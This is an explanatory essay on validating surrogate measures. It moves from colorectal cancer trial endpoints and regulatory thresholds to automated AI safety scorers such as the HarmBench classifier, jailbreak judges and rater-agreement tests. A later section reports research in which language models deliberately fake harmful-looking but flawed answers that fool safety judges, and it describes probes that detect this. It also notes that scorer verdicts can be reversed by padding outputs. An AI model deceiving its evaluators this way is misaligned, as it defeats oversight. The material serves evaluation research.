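To find it, researchers fit a line through the effects from past trials and draw 95% prediction limits around it. For a surrogate effect a, with intercept g₀, slope g₁ and prediction error s, the upper limit for the outcome effect is roughly:

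g₀ + g₁a + 1.96s

When the effects are logarithms of hazard ratios, negative values are benefits. The threshold is therefore the value of a at which the upper limit reaches zero, and beyond it even the upper limit is a benefit.

In *Exploring and validating surrogate endpoints in colorectal cancer*, Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008) calculated the threshold from the 18 colon cancer trials. They varied how long patients were followed for disease-free survival but always predicted overall survival at five years.

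| Follow-up for disease-free survival | Correlation of effects | Hazard ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.86 | 0.61 or lower |
| 2 years | 0.92 | 0.77 or lower |
| 3 years | 0.92 | 0.81 or lower |

Researchers could predict longer survival from one-year results only if a drug cut the rate of recurrence or death by at least 39%, even though the correlation at one year looks fairly strong. With three-year results, a 19% cut is enough.

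For three-year follow-up, the fitted line was log HR(overall) = 0.03 + 0.90 × log HR(disease-free). A new drug with a disease-free hazard ratio of 0.80 would have a predicted hazard ratio for death of about 0.84 and would just pass the threshold. But the threshold is calculated as if the new trial measured the surrogate effect perfectly. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues recommend in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (2008) that the whole confidence interval lie beyond the threshold. If the interval around 0.80 ran from 0.70 to 0.91, the drug would not qualify.

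Burzykowski and colleagues also tested the line on three Japanese trials, with 5,233 patients, that they hadn't used to fit it. In all eight comparisons, the observed effect on overall survival fell within the prediction limits, but the limits were wide, so the test was not very demanding. In one comparison, the line predicted a hazard ratio for death of 0.73 and the trial found 0.91. None of the predictions excluded zero effect, and the trials' own survival data didn't show an effect either.

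### Better treatment after relapse, and new kinds of drug

In the original trials, patients who relapsed usually died about a year later. As treatment improved, the gap grew to about two years, which weakened the link between relapse by year three and death by year five. *Association between disease-free survival and overall survival when survival is prolonged* (2010) simulated this change by doubling the time from relapse to death for the original 20,898 patients. The R² between effects on disease-free survival and five-year overall survival was 0.51, compared with 0.85 for the original correlation of 0.92. It was 0.67 with six years of follow-up for overall survival and 0.70 with seven.

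A trial that added the drug oxaliplatin to fluorouracil shows the delay. *Updates in Gastrointestinal Oncology* reports that 76.5% of patients on the combination were free of disease at three years, compared with 71.6% of those treated without oxaliplatin. At five years, 80.3% of the combination group and 78.3% of the other group were alive, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. In a similar trial, the survival benefit for patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes (stage III) became significant only after six years.

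Later pooled analyses gave mixed results. Sargent, Shi and colleagues (2011), in *Two or three year disease-free survival (DFS) as a primary end-point*, examined six newer trials with 12,676 patients. Their statistical model gave an R² between 0.17 and 0.49 for all patients, but at least 0.79 for those in stage III. Simpler calculations on all patients gave 0.58 to 0.76. With six trials, the result can depend so much on the method that both the low and high figures are weak evidence about the surrogate. Yin, Salem and colleagues (2022), in *Reevaluating disease-free survival as an endpoint vs overall survival*, examined nine trials with 18,396 stage III patients and obtained 0.82 with one method and 0.92 with another. The surrogate appears to have remained valid in stage III after treatment changed, but the evidence is weaker for stage II, in which the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes.

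The evidence is less reassuring in advanced colorectal cancer, where the usual surrogate is progression-free survival, the time until the tumour grows or the patient dies. An early analysis of ten trials gave an R² of 0.98, but a later one, with 22 trials and 16,762 patients, gave 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatment after progression may be part of the reason. Chance may also have contributed. In Buyse and colleagues' 2008 analysis, also of ten trials, removing one trial of 150 patients that had found an extreme benefit lowered the correlation of effects from 0.99 to 0.74 and the threshold from a hazard ratio of 0.86 to 0.77. They found nothing wrong with the trial and so had no good reason to exclude it.

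The fitted line may not hold for new kinds of drug, because it was estimated from trials of older ones. Bevacizumab blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels, whereas the older drugs kill dividing cells. *Recent advances in gastrointestinal oncology* describes a trial with about 2,700 patients that added bevacizumab to chemotherapy after surgery. After one year, 94.3% of patients on bevacizumab were free of disease, compared with 90.7% of the others. These figures imply a hazard ratio of about 0.60, just low enough to meet the one-year threshold of 0.61 from the older trials. But the benefit faded once patients stopped taking the drug, and at three years the figures were 77.4% and 75.5%, which did not differ significantly. The implied hazard ratio was then about 0.91, far too high to meet the three-year threshold, so a prediction based on the one-year result would have overestimated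 the drug's benefit.

Such predictions assume, as Margueritte and colleagues state formally, that people with the same background and surrogate values have the same distribution of outcomes in the new experiment as in the old data. Nobody can check this for a new class of drug until some trials of that class have measured the outcome. Three of the trials that Yin and colleagues pooled tested biological drugs and gave results consistent with the rest, which supports using the surrogate for similar drugs. A surrogate validated in one disease may also not be valid in a related one. Saad and Buyse (2020), in *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, knew of no formally validated surrogate for rectal cancer, although the line from the colon cancer trials had predicted the Japanese rectal cancer results fairly well.

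### What regulators accept

US regulators distinguish between validated surrogates and those "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. According to *Confirming Hope*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, a validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, while a reasonably likely one can support accelerated approval of a drug for a serious or life-threatening disease. The manufacturer must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw the approval if the manufacturer fails to do so. The FDA treats complete response in breast cancer as reasonably likely, despite the R² of 0.03. It also considers evidence about biological mechanisms, so it doesn't require a high trial-level R².

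Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefit of new drugs, set numerical thresholds in 2011. It regards a surrogate as valid if the lower confidence limit for the correlation of effects is at least 0.85 in reliable studies, and as invalid if the upper limit is 0.7 or below. Otherwise, validity is unclear, but a trial can still support a conclusion if its effect on the surrogate lies beyond the surrogate threshold effect.

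These limits apply to the correlation, so any R² must first be converted to its square root. Complete response in breast cancer fails because the upper limit for its correlation is 0.5. Disease-free survival in the original colon cancer trials passes, with a lower limit of 0.90 at three years. Yin and colleagues' results pass with one method (0.91) but fall into the unclear range with the other (0.82), although both methods use the same patients.

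Many surrogates that regulators accept have much weaker support. The FDA's public table lists more than 200 that have supported an approval or could do so, but doesn't give the strength of evidence for any of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a review of 15 FDA validation studies for cancer drugs found a strong correlation with overall survival in only one. In colorectal cancer, *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) graded 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for overall survival. Only disease-free survival consistently had high-quality evidence, with a median R² of 0.92. The median was 0.55 for progression-free survival and 0.33 for tumour shrinkage.

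The confirmation meant to make up for weak evidence may come late. Manufacturers have little incentive to run a trial that might discredit a surrogate they have already used. In 2016 the FDA gave accelerated approval to eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because it slightly increased a muscle protein. The agency later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate, and when the Federation of American Scientists wrote about them, no completed study had confirmed a benefit for patients. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because of its effect on a protein in the brain, although FDA statisticians had found no association between changes in that protein and clinical outcomes in the drug's main trials.

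There is still a good case for accepting weaker evidence in some circumstances. In one type of early breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about 6 years for 20% of patients to relapse or die, but 13 years for 20% to die. Patients who need a better drug now can't wait another seven years. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year, and a drug that improves the surrogate has a 70% chance of preventing a tenth of those deaths and a 30% chance of increasing them by a tenth. Approving it early saves 400 lives a year on average. But this result depends heavily on how much harm the drug does if it fails. If it would double the deaths, roughly as the CAST drugs did, early approval causes 2,300 more deaths a year on average. So the case for accepting weaker evidence is strongest when patients have few alternatives, serious harm is unlikely, and a confirmatory trial is already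 under way to limit how long a mistake can last.

### An analogous licence for a safety scorer

No regulator licenses safety scorers in this way, so the licence described here is only an analogy. It would let a developer use the score instead of human harm ratings for a stated purpose, such as comparing how versions of one model family respond to single English-language requests after refusal training. It would specify the scorer version, its threshold, and the rubric and raters that define the outcome.

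The evidence would come from past interventions for which the developer had measured the effects on both the automated score and human ratings. If the developer had 20 pairs of model versions, with human ratings of the same number of answers from each version, the licence would include the individual-level association between score and rating and, separately, the trial-level R², each with a confidence interval. A million scored answers from two versions would provide only one pair of effects. If each version were compared with its predecessor, an error in measuring one version would affect two comparisons, so the analysis would have to allow for dependence between pairs.

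The licence would then include a surrogate threshold effect. Suppose this were a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the flag rate. A new version with a fall of 2 points and a confidence interval of 1.2 to 2.8 would still need human ratings, because the interval extends below 1.5. A version trained against the scorer itself, or by a method that none of the 20 pairs had used, would also need human ratings because the licence would not cover it.

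A provisional licence could work like accelerated approval. If attackers were already exploiting a weakness, a developer might release a fix based on its score, have people rate a random sample of the updated model's answers by a set date, and withdraw the fix if the ratings didn't confirm the improvement. Outside such emergencies, there is less reason to accept weak evidence than in medicine, because people can rate a few thousand answers in days or weeks, while a cancer trial may need another seven years to count deaths.

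## HarmBench and annotator tests: replacing raters because the scorer agrees with them

Few developers have human ratings for 20 pairs of model versions. Developers usually show instead that most of the scorer's labels match human labels for the same set of answers. This agreement corresponds to the individual-level association in a cancer trial, which on its own is poor evidence about effects. It can still justify replacing human ratings for some purposes.

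The case for replacing raters is strongest when a developer finalizes the scorer, draws a random sample of the answers it will score, and has several people label each one without seeing the score. The scorer's error rates in the sample estimate its error rates on the remaining answers, with uncertainty only from sampling. If the scorer agrees with people on 93% of 1,000 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91.4% to 94.6%. The developer doesn't need a theory of why the scorer works or data on past interventions. But the argument depends on every part of this setup, and real validations usually have only some of the parts.

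### The HarmBench classifier in 2024

HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful requests that researchers use to compare jailbreaks and defenses. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) used it to test 18 attack methods on 33 models, which produced far more answers than people could read. For most requests, they relied on a classifier, a version of Meta's Llama 2 13B they fine-tuned to detect whether an answer carried out the request.

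The HarmBench rubric counted an answer as harmful if the model did what the request asked or clearly tried to. Faulty keylogger code counted, as did harmful answers with a warning attached. Vague or very short answers did not count, nor did answers that only discussed the request. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to separate a model's safety from its competence, so a "harmful" label means the model tried to do what was asked, whether or not its answer would work.

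To build the classifier, the HarmBench team first wrote and adjusted GPT-4 prompts until the model's labels closely matched the majority human label on about 600 answers. Then, in each of 15 rounds, they generated 10,000 to 15,000 new answers with a range of chat models, had GPT-4 label them, and added the ones GPT-4 and the current classifier disagreed on to the training set. Then they retrained the classifier from the original Llama model.

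The finished classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of the 600 answers. GPT-4, with a prompt from an earlier paper, agreed on 88.4%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, on 66.9%. Mazeika and colleagues also tested three kinds of unusual text. Their classifier was right on 95.7% of answers that began with a refusal and then complied, 98.0% of harmless texts taken from an unrelated dataset, and 93.4% of harmful answers to some other request. Llama Guard was right on only 50.8% of the answers that began with a refusal.

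This was a careful validation for its time, but the 600 answers were not fully held out. Mazeika and colleagues had tuned GPT-4's prompts on them, and they trained the classifier on GPT-4's labels. They also tracked accuracy on the same answers from round to round. They had chosen the answers using the classifier's verdicts, so that the set would contain both harmful and harmless ones. This made the test set useful, but it was not a random sample of the answers the classifier would later score.

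### The 2026 re-check

Two years later, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested the classifier again on 596 of these answers, along with three general-purpose language models given a short grading prompt. Three people had labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The reported figures imply that the majority label was "harmful" for 270 answers, or 45%. The specificities and the last column below follow from that number.

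| Scorer | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Agreement with people | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 84% | 83.5% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 87% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 99% | 94.0% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 99% | 88.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

A researcher who reported the share of flagged answers as the attack success rate could therefore publish anything from 3% to 53% for the same answers, depending on the scorer. Precision does not reveal this problem, since Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision in the table but misses more than four fifths of the harmful answers. Percent agreement is not much more informative, because a scorer that never flagged anything would agree with people on 55% of this set, only two points less than Qwen2.5-3B.

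The three prompted models are small, and Gao did not tune the prompt, so these sensitivities are not typical of the best scorers now available. They do show that "a language model graded the answers" does not sufficiently describe a method. A validation covers one model with one prompt, so changing either requires a new validation.

The classifier also did somewhat worse than in 2024, with 59 errors instead of 41. Gao ran a compressed version, which gave the same label as the original on 98.7% of the answers. Compression could explain only about eight of the 18 extra errors.

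Gao recommends correcting a reported attack success rate by multiplying it by the scorer's precision. On this set, that lowers the classifier's rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. The correction fails when harm is rarer, because precision then falls. If a well-defended model gave harmful answers to 3% of attacks, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 18% of its answers. Multiplying by 0.835, the precision on this set, would give 15%, five times the true rate. Rogan and Gladen's correction would give the correct 3%.

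In robustness tests, Gao also found that adding to an output without changing its harmful text could reverse the verdicts of all four scorers. The prompted models' verdicts were much easier to reverse.

### Comparing the scorer with one rater at a time

Whether 90% agreement is high enough depends on how often individual raters themselves disagree with the majority, which varies by task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes using the raters themselves as the standard. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

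The researcher sets one rater aside, then compares both that rater's label and the scorer's label on each item with the remaining raters' labels. If the remaining raters chose harmful, harmful and harmless, a scorer that chose harmful matches two of them and an excluded rater who chose harmless matches one, so the scorer does better on that item. The researcher then calculates the share of items on which the scorer did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the scorer. Ties count towards both shares.

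The scorer beats the rater if the scorer's share is significantly greater than the rater's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the lower cost of automated labels. The researcher repeats the comparison for every rater and corrects for the number of tests. The scorer passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose the scorer does better than one rater on 15 of 100 items, worse on 20 and equally well on 65. The scorer then does at least as well as the rater on 80% of items, and the rater does at least as well as the scorer on 85%. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.2 the scorer passes the test against this rater (t = −2.5), but with 0.1 it does not (t = −0.8). The same labels can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether the raters were experts or crowd workers.

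For harm ratings, the margin may need to be smaller for experts than for other raters, because developers hire experts for subjects such as biological weapons, where missing a harmful answer could matter most. A larger margin for experts makes sense if the aim is to save money, since experts cost more. Developers can choose a smaller margin, and Calderon and colleagues note that high-stakes uses may call for a scorer to beat more than half of the raters.

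In the paper's own experiments with six language models and ten datasets, at least one model passed the test on nine of the datasets. Results varied even within a dataset. In describing skin lesions, models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape. In a dataset of emotional support for queer young people, raters judged ten aspects of each answer. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other aspects. A rubric for harm may also combine several judgments, such as whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how severe the consequences could be. A scorer that passes on one of these could fail on another, so each needs its own test.

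Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test for cases in which a single expert provides the reference labels and the scorer might replace non-expert raters. Dev and colleagues made a similar comparison in RAND's autograder study, and their results support replacing non-experts in some cases. Replacing the experts would require comparing the scorer's disagreements with them to the experts' disagreements with one another. Calderon and colleagues warn that almost any scorer looks good beside weak raters, so the choice of non-experts matters too.

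### Replacing one label on every item

The test by Calderon and colleagues follows individual raters across many items. Large labelling projects often don't work that way, because each person labels a few items and leaves, or the published data omit who labelled what. In November 2026, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, published a version that needs only several human labels per item, whoever gave them. It works as follows:

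1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, with replacement, as large as the original set.
2. For each sampled item, draw k human labels, usually three. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one of its labels, chosen at random, with the scorer's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha over all the items for the human panels, R_h, and for the mixed panels, R_m.
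5. Calculate R_m − R_h and add a margin.
6. Repeat several hundred times. The scorer passes if at least about 95% of the results are above zero.

The last step is a test of non-inferiority. It doesn't require the scorer to be better than a person, only that replacing a person lowers agreement by less than the margin, which is:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here 1 − R_h is the disagreement among people, c is the proportional increase in disagreement that the researcher will accept, and k_c is the panel size for which the researcher chose c. Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1 with k_c = 3.

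If human raters have an alpha of 0.60 and each panel has three labels, the margin is 0.1 × (3/3) × 0.40, or 0.04. The mixed panels must therefore have an alpha above 0.56, so disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44. With panels of six, the margin is only 0.02, because replacing one rater affects only five of the 15 pairs of labels, compared with two of the three pairs in a panel of three.

The margin also limits how much more the scorer may disagree with a person than people disagree with each other. The scorer is in 2/k of the panel's pairs, so any extra disagreement raises the panel's overall disagreement by 2/k times as much. If the scorer uses each label about as often as people do, setting this increase equal to the margin gives a limit of c × k_c / 2, or 15% more disagreement, for any panel size. When two people disagree on about 20% of the answers, a scorer and a person may disagree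 on at most about 23%. In practice the limit is stricter because the test also allows for sampling error.

Omar and colleagues checked the test in simulations where they knew the correct labels. With four possible labels and 200 items, scorers that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and those that made more passed less than 5% of the time. With four labels and 100 items, the better scorers passed 88% of the time. With only two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", the better scorers passed 82% of the time even with 200 items, so a test of a yes/no safety scorer needs more labelled answers.

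The margin grows with human disagreement, which makes the test easier to pass. At an alpha of 0.20 the margin is 0.08, so a scorer can pass even if replacing one label removes two fifths of the agreement. When simulated people had an alpha below 0.05, a scorer that labelled at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs. It never passed when their alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only at 0.2 or above.

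### How often language models passed

Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 pairs of a model and a dataset. With the default prompt, which asked the model to reason before answering, 71 pairs passed (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each model, 95 passed (47%), though this figure is somewhat generous because it counts only the best of several attempts. Models that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100.

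One image dataset had independently established correct labels. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person on that dataset, eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate labellers, although sorting pictures into categories is a clearer task than judging harm.

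Results on datasets closer to harm ratings were mixed. None of the 11 models passed on the severity of hate speech, although people agreed moderately well (alpha 0.53). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were among those that passed on abusive messages to chatbots, where people agreed more (0.72). Four models passed with their best prompt on DICES-350, a set of 350 conversations that 123 people each rated for safety, with human agreement of only 0.20. Nine passed Calderon and colleagues' test on the same conversations. Nobody knows which verdicts are right, because the people's labels are the only standard available.

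DICES-350 also records each rater's age, education, gender and race. Omar and colleagues used these to divide the raters into 13 overlapping groups and repeated the test within each group. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three models narrowly failed among Latinx raters, but with 13 tests per model, some narrow failures could be due to chance. A pooled test mostly measures agreement with the largest groups, so a developer who wants the scorer to reflect smaller groups has to test agreement with those groups separately.

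Neither test can detect errors that raters and the scorer share. If both mistake a confident tone for dangerous knowledge, they will agree, and the scorer will pass.

### Similar answers, similar models

Agreement with human raters supports using a scorer on more answers like the ones they labelled, from similar models facing similar requests. The evidence weakens quickly outside that range. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared several scorers on a different labelled set of 200 responses to jailbreaks and 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 78.3% of this set, compared with 93.2% of the set that Mazeika and colleagues had used. Differences in how people applied the labels may account for some of the drop, but a developer who relied on the original figure would have expected about 7 disagreements per 100 answers instead of about 22.

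Even checking agreement separately for each model may not show whether a scorer can compare two models accurately. Suppose both give harmful answers to 45% of attacks, and the scorer agrees with people on 93% of each model's answers. If all its errors are false flags on one model and missed harm on the other, the measured rates will be 52% and 38%, a difference of 14 percentage points between two equally harmful models.

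Overall agreement can also hide a complete failure on a small category. If two of 100 labelled answers concern chemical weapons, a scorer can miss both and still pass, as long as it agrees with people better than a typical rater does on the other 98.

Selecting or training answers to score well produces answers unlike any in the labelled set. Mazeika and colleagues therefore told researchers not to optimize attacks against the main classifier and gave them a second one to use instead, built from a different base model and half of the training data. On the human-labelled answers, the second classifier made 51 errors and the main one made 41, and both were wrong on 26 of the same answers. Mazeika and colleagues judged the classifiers different enough for the main one's results to stay valid when attacks are optimized against the second.

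However, the two classifiers share many more errors than the three or four expected if their errors were independent. Some shared errors may come from ambiguous answers or mistaken human labels, but both classifiers were also trained on GPT-4's verdicts and may have the same weaknesses as a result. An attack that exploits an error in the second classifier could therefore often work on the main one too. A second scorer is a better safeguard if it has different training data as well as a different base model, and human ratings of the optimized answers are better still.

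### A grade that allows one unsafe answer in a thousand

*AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its top grade requires at least 99.9% of answers to be safe, so a scorer that agrees with people almost perfectly can still give the wrong grade.

Suppose a benchmark with this threshold collects 10,000 answers, so a model can have at most 10 flags and still get the top grade. A scorer with a specificity of 99.9% will flag about 10 answers from a perfectly safe model, which will miss the top grade by chance about 42% of the time. With a specificity of 99.5%, the scorer will wrongly flag about 50 answers, and the model will almost never get the top grade. The HarmBench classifier wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless texts in its 2024 test, which would be 200 out of 10,000.

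A sample of 100 labelled answers is too small to show that the scorer is accurate enough. Even if the scorer flags none of 100 harmless answers, its true false-flag rate could still be as high as 3%, which is 30 times the grade's limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, people would have to label about 3,000 harmless answers, and the scorer would have to flag none of them. The human labels would also need to be unusually reliable, since disagreement between raters on even one answer in 100 introduces more uncertainty than the grade's limit allows.

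Missed harm can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose 30 of a model's 10,000 answers are harmful, three times the limit, and the scorer flags no harmless answers but catches only 30% of the harmful ones. It will flag nine answers, which is below the limit, so the model will get the top grade. Even a random sample of 1,000 of the answers that passed would contain only about two of the 21 harmful answers the scorer missed.

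## Answers that only sound harmful: what a human rating measures

Agreement with people is good evidence for a scorer only if people can tell which answers are harmful. Some language models make this difficult by responding to dangerous requests with answers that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors that make them useless. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) call this behavior strategic dishonesty and report that it fooled every scorer they tested that judges an answer by its text. A human rater without expert knowledge has little more than the text to judge by.

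### Models that fake a harmful answer

According to Papernotes' *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, an automated summary of the study, the researchers gave more than 80 models a multiple-choice test. The prompt contained a harmful request and told the model that it could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. The model could fake an answer, refuse, or really comply. It reasoned in writing, chose an option and then responded to the request.

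Many leading models chose to fake, but this varied unpredictably even within a family. Grok-3 rarely did, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. More capable models weren't clearly more inclined to fake (the correlation was 0.21 across 41 models, which could be chance), but their fakes were more convincing. Because the prompt offered faking as an option and gave an example, these results don't show how often models fake in ordinary use.

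To test scorers, the researchers told models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. They removed refusals and ran eight scorers on the rest, including the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard and StrongREJECT, a grading prompt with a detailed rubric. The scorers counted more of the fake answers as successful jailbreaks when a more capable model had written them. Llama Guard seemed to do best only because it also misses a lot of real harm. StrongREJECT grades usefulness separately from refusal, but it couldn't distinguish fake answers from really harmful ones, even with GPT-5-mini as the grader.

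The evidence that the fake answers were harmless is mostly that the models wrote them to be wrong, either on their own or because the researchers told them to. That is reasonable evidence about a set of answers but weak evidence about any single one, since a model trying to write useless instructions may still include correct parts. Non-experts and weaker models can't check such technical answers.

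The researchers therefore also used maths problems, which have known solutions. They wrote each problem in two versions with the same structure, one with a harmful theme and one with a harmless theme. If a model solves the harmless version but gets the harmful one wrong, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation.

### What internal probes detected

A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The researchers trained probes on pairs of honest and dishonest responses about the same facts, and averaged each probe's score over the words of an answer. On three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fakes and at most 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests.

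These figures come from comparing fakes with harmless answers to everyday questions. A developer measuring harm needs to separate fakes from answers that would work, and the maths problems are a closer test of that. On those problems, the probes' average F1 (a combination of sensitivity and precision, with a maximum of 100%) was 49%, although it exceeded 75% for larger models. Language models that read the written reasoning scored about the same, 44% and 47%.

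The probes seem to detect something that affects what the models write. Shifting the activations in one direction lowered the share of newly wrong answers to the harmful maths problems from about 52% to 5%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 96%.

But even a perfect probe for dishonesty would not measure harm. A model can make an honest mistake that makes its answer useless, or try to write fake instructions and accidentally give ones that work. Probes also require access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), whose method the researchers followed, reports that its probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary chat, but concludes that this performance is insufficient as a robust defence.

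### One answer under three rubrics

Whether the scorers made a mistake depends on what they were meant to predict. Because the HarmBench rubric counts failed attempts, a rater who follows it has to flag a convincing fake, and so does an accurate scorer. Under a rubric based on whether the answer would help a wrongdoer, the same flag is an error.

The table shows how some typical answers to a harmful request fare under three possible outcomes.

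| Answer | Did the model comply? | Would it help a wrongdoer? | Does it make harm more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, but insults the user | No | No | Possibly, to the user |
| Agrees to help, then gives no instructions | Depends on the rubric | No | No |
| Gives convincing instructions that don't work | Yes | No | Usually not |
| Gives working instructions that are easy to find online | Yes | Yes | Very little |
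| Gives working instructions that are hard to find | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone uses them |

Scorers may not follow any of these definitions consistently. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that prompted language models overrate the harm in answers that agree to help and then stop. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that classifiers trained to detect harmful content can flag toxic language that doesn't answer the request, and that harmful answers may use neutral language.

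The choice of rubric can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose the old version of a model gives 200 useless fakes and 100 working answers to 1,000 harmful requests, and refuses the other 700. The new version gives 350 fakes and 50 working answers, and refuses the rest. Compliance has risen from 30% to 40%, but the share of requests that get a working answer has fallen from 10% to 5%. A scorer that flags every fake and working answer but no refusals has perfect precision for compliance in both versions. For usefulness, its precision is 33% on the old version and 12.5% on the new one.

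In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built a scorer called SEAV to measure usefulness. It splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources, checks that the order makes sense, and then grades the whole answer. They compared it with other methods on 154 answers that models had written after choosing dishonesty in the multiple-choice test. They also measured how often each method agreed with human labels on a separate set of 262 answers. Every method ran on Gemini 3 Flash.

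| Method | Dishonest answers counted as successful jailbreaks | Agreement with human labels on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% | 92.0% |
| JADES, which grades parts of the request separately | 79.2% | 81.3% |
| Simple grading prompt | 57.8% | 87.0% |
| Simple grading prompt with web search | 57.1% | 86.3% |
| SEAV | 42.2% | 91.6% |

StrongREJECT's scores matched human ratings most often, but it also accepted nearly all the dishonest answers. A developer who chose a scorer by how well it matched human ratings would not have seen this problem. Adding web search to the simple prompt made almost no difference, so access to facts alone wasn't enough.

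Wu and colleagues didn't check that each of the 154 answers was wrong. Some of the 42.2% that SEAV accepted may therefore be fakes that happen to work, and others may be SEAV's errors. SEAV accepted only 18.2% with a different underlying model and search tool, so its results depend heavily on the setup. In a small check on harmless how-to instructions, it accepted steps as vague as "tighten until secure".

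They then applied SEAV to answers that four benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench, 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix and 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz, but none of 77 from JailbreakQR. These rejections don't prove the labels wrong, because a benchmark that counts compliance as success can correctly include an answer that doesn't work.

Compliance is the better measure of whether refusal training worked. Raters can usually judge it from the text, and a model that complies but gives useless answers may become dangerous once it is more capable. Usefulness is better for estimating the risk of misuse, but judging it takes expertise. Wu and colleagues accept that for some requests, such as those for weapons of mass destruction, any answer other than a refusal should count as a failure. A developer could report both measures, with separate human ratings and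 error rates for each.

### Raters who disagree about harm

People using the same rubric can still rate the same answer differently. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, the average kappa between raters on whether an answer was harmful was 0.31, and the lowest was 0.10. Among the answers that raters agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. A further rater settled the disputed answers, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall rate to 23.6%. These figures imply about 520 answers in total, so the overall rate could have been anywhere from about 13%, if that rater had called every disputed answer safe, to about 40%, if the rater had called them all harmful.

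Some of this variation comes from how strict each rater is. Rasch models, which testing experts developed to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering, can estimate strictness. In a simple version for safety ratings, P is the probability that rater j marks conversation i unsafe, h is the harmfulness of the conversation and s is the strictness of the rater:

log(P / (1 − P)) = h_i + s_j

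If h is 0, a rater with a strictness of 0 marks the conversation unsafe half the time, and one with a strictness of 1 does so 73% of the time.

In 2025, researchers fitted a more detailed model to 36,400 ratings of the conversations in DICES-350, from 104 raters. Asian raters marked conversations unsafe 39.1% of the time, white raters 28.7% and all other raters 33.9%. The difference between Asian and white raters was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but those groups had only 21 and 25 people, so a few unusually strict or lenient raters could have strongly affected the result. The differences also varied by topic. Age and gender had no clear effect.

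The gap of 10 percentage points arose on identical conversations and is about six times the difference between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's test of harmless responses. A developer who has one group rate the old version and another rate the new one could therefore mistake a difference between raters for an effect of training. Assigning raters to answers at random avoids this systematic error. Larger panels also help, although in simulations based on the same ratings, going from three raters to ten raised average reliability only from 62% to 70%.

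*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) treats differences in rater strictness as measurement error and uses a Rasch model to remove them, demonstrating the method on ratings of text summaries. This makes sense if strict raters just use a lower threshold, but the model can't distinguish them from raters who notice harm that others miss. In *DisaBench*, raters gave their highest harm ratings to the kinds of request that matched their own experience of disability. Removing those differences could make the ratings more consistent but less accurate.

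We also can't infer much about individual raters from their demographic groups. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that moral values and individual rating habits predict safety labels better than broad demographic categories do. Collecting that information is expensive, so demographics remain a useful substitute.

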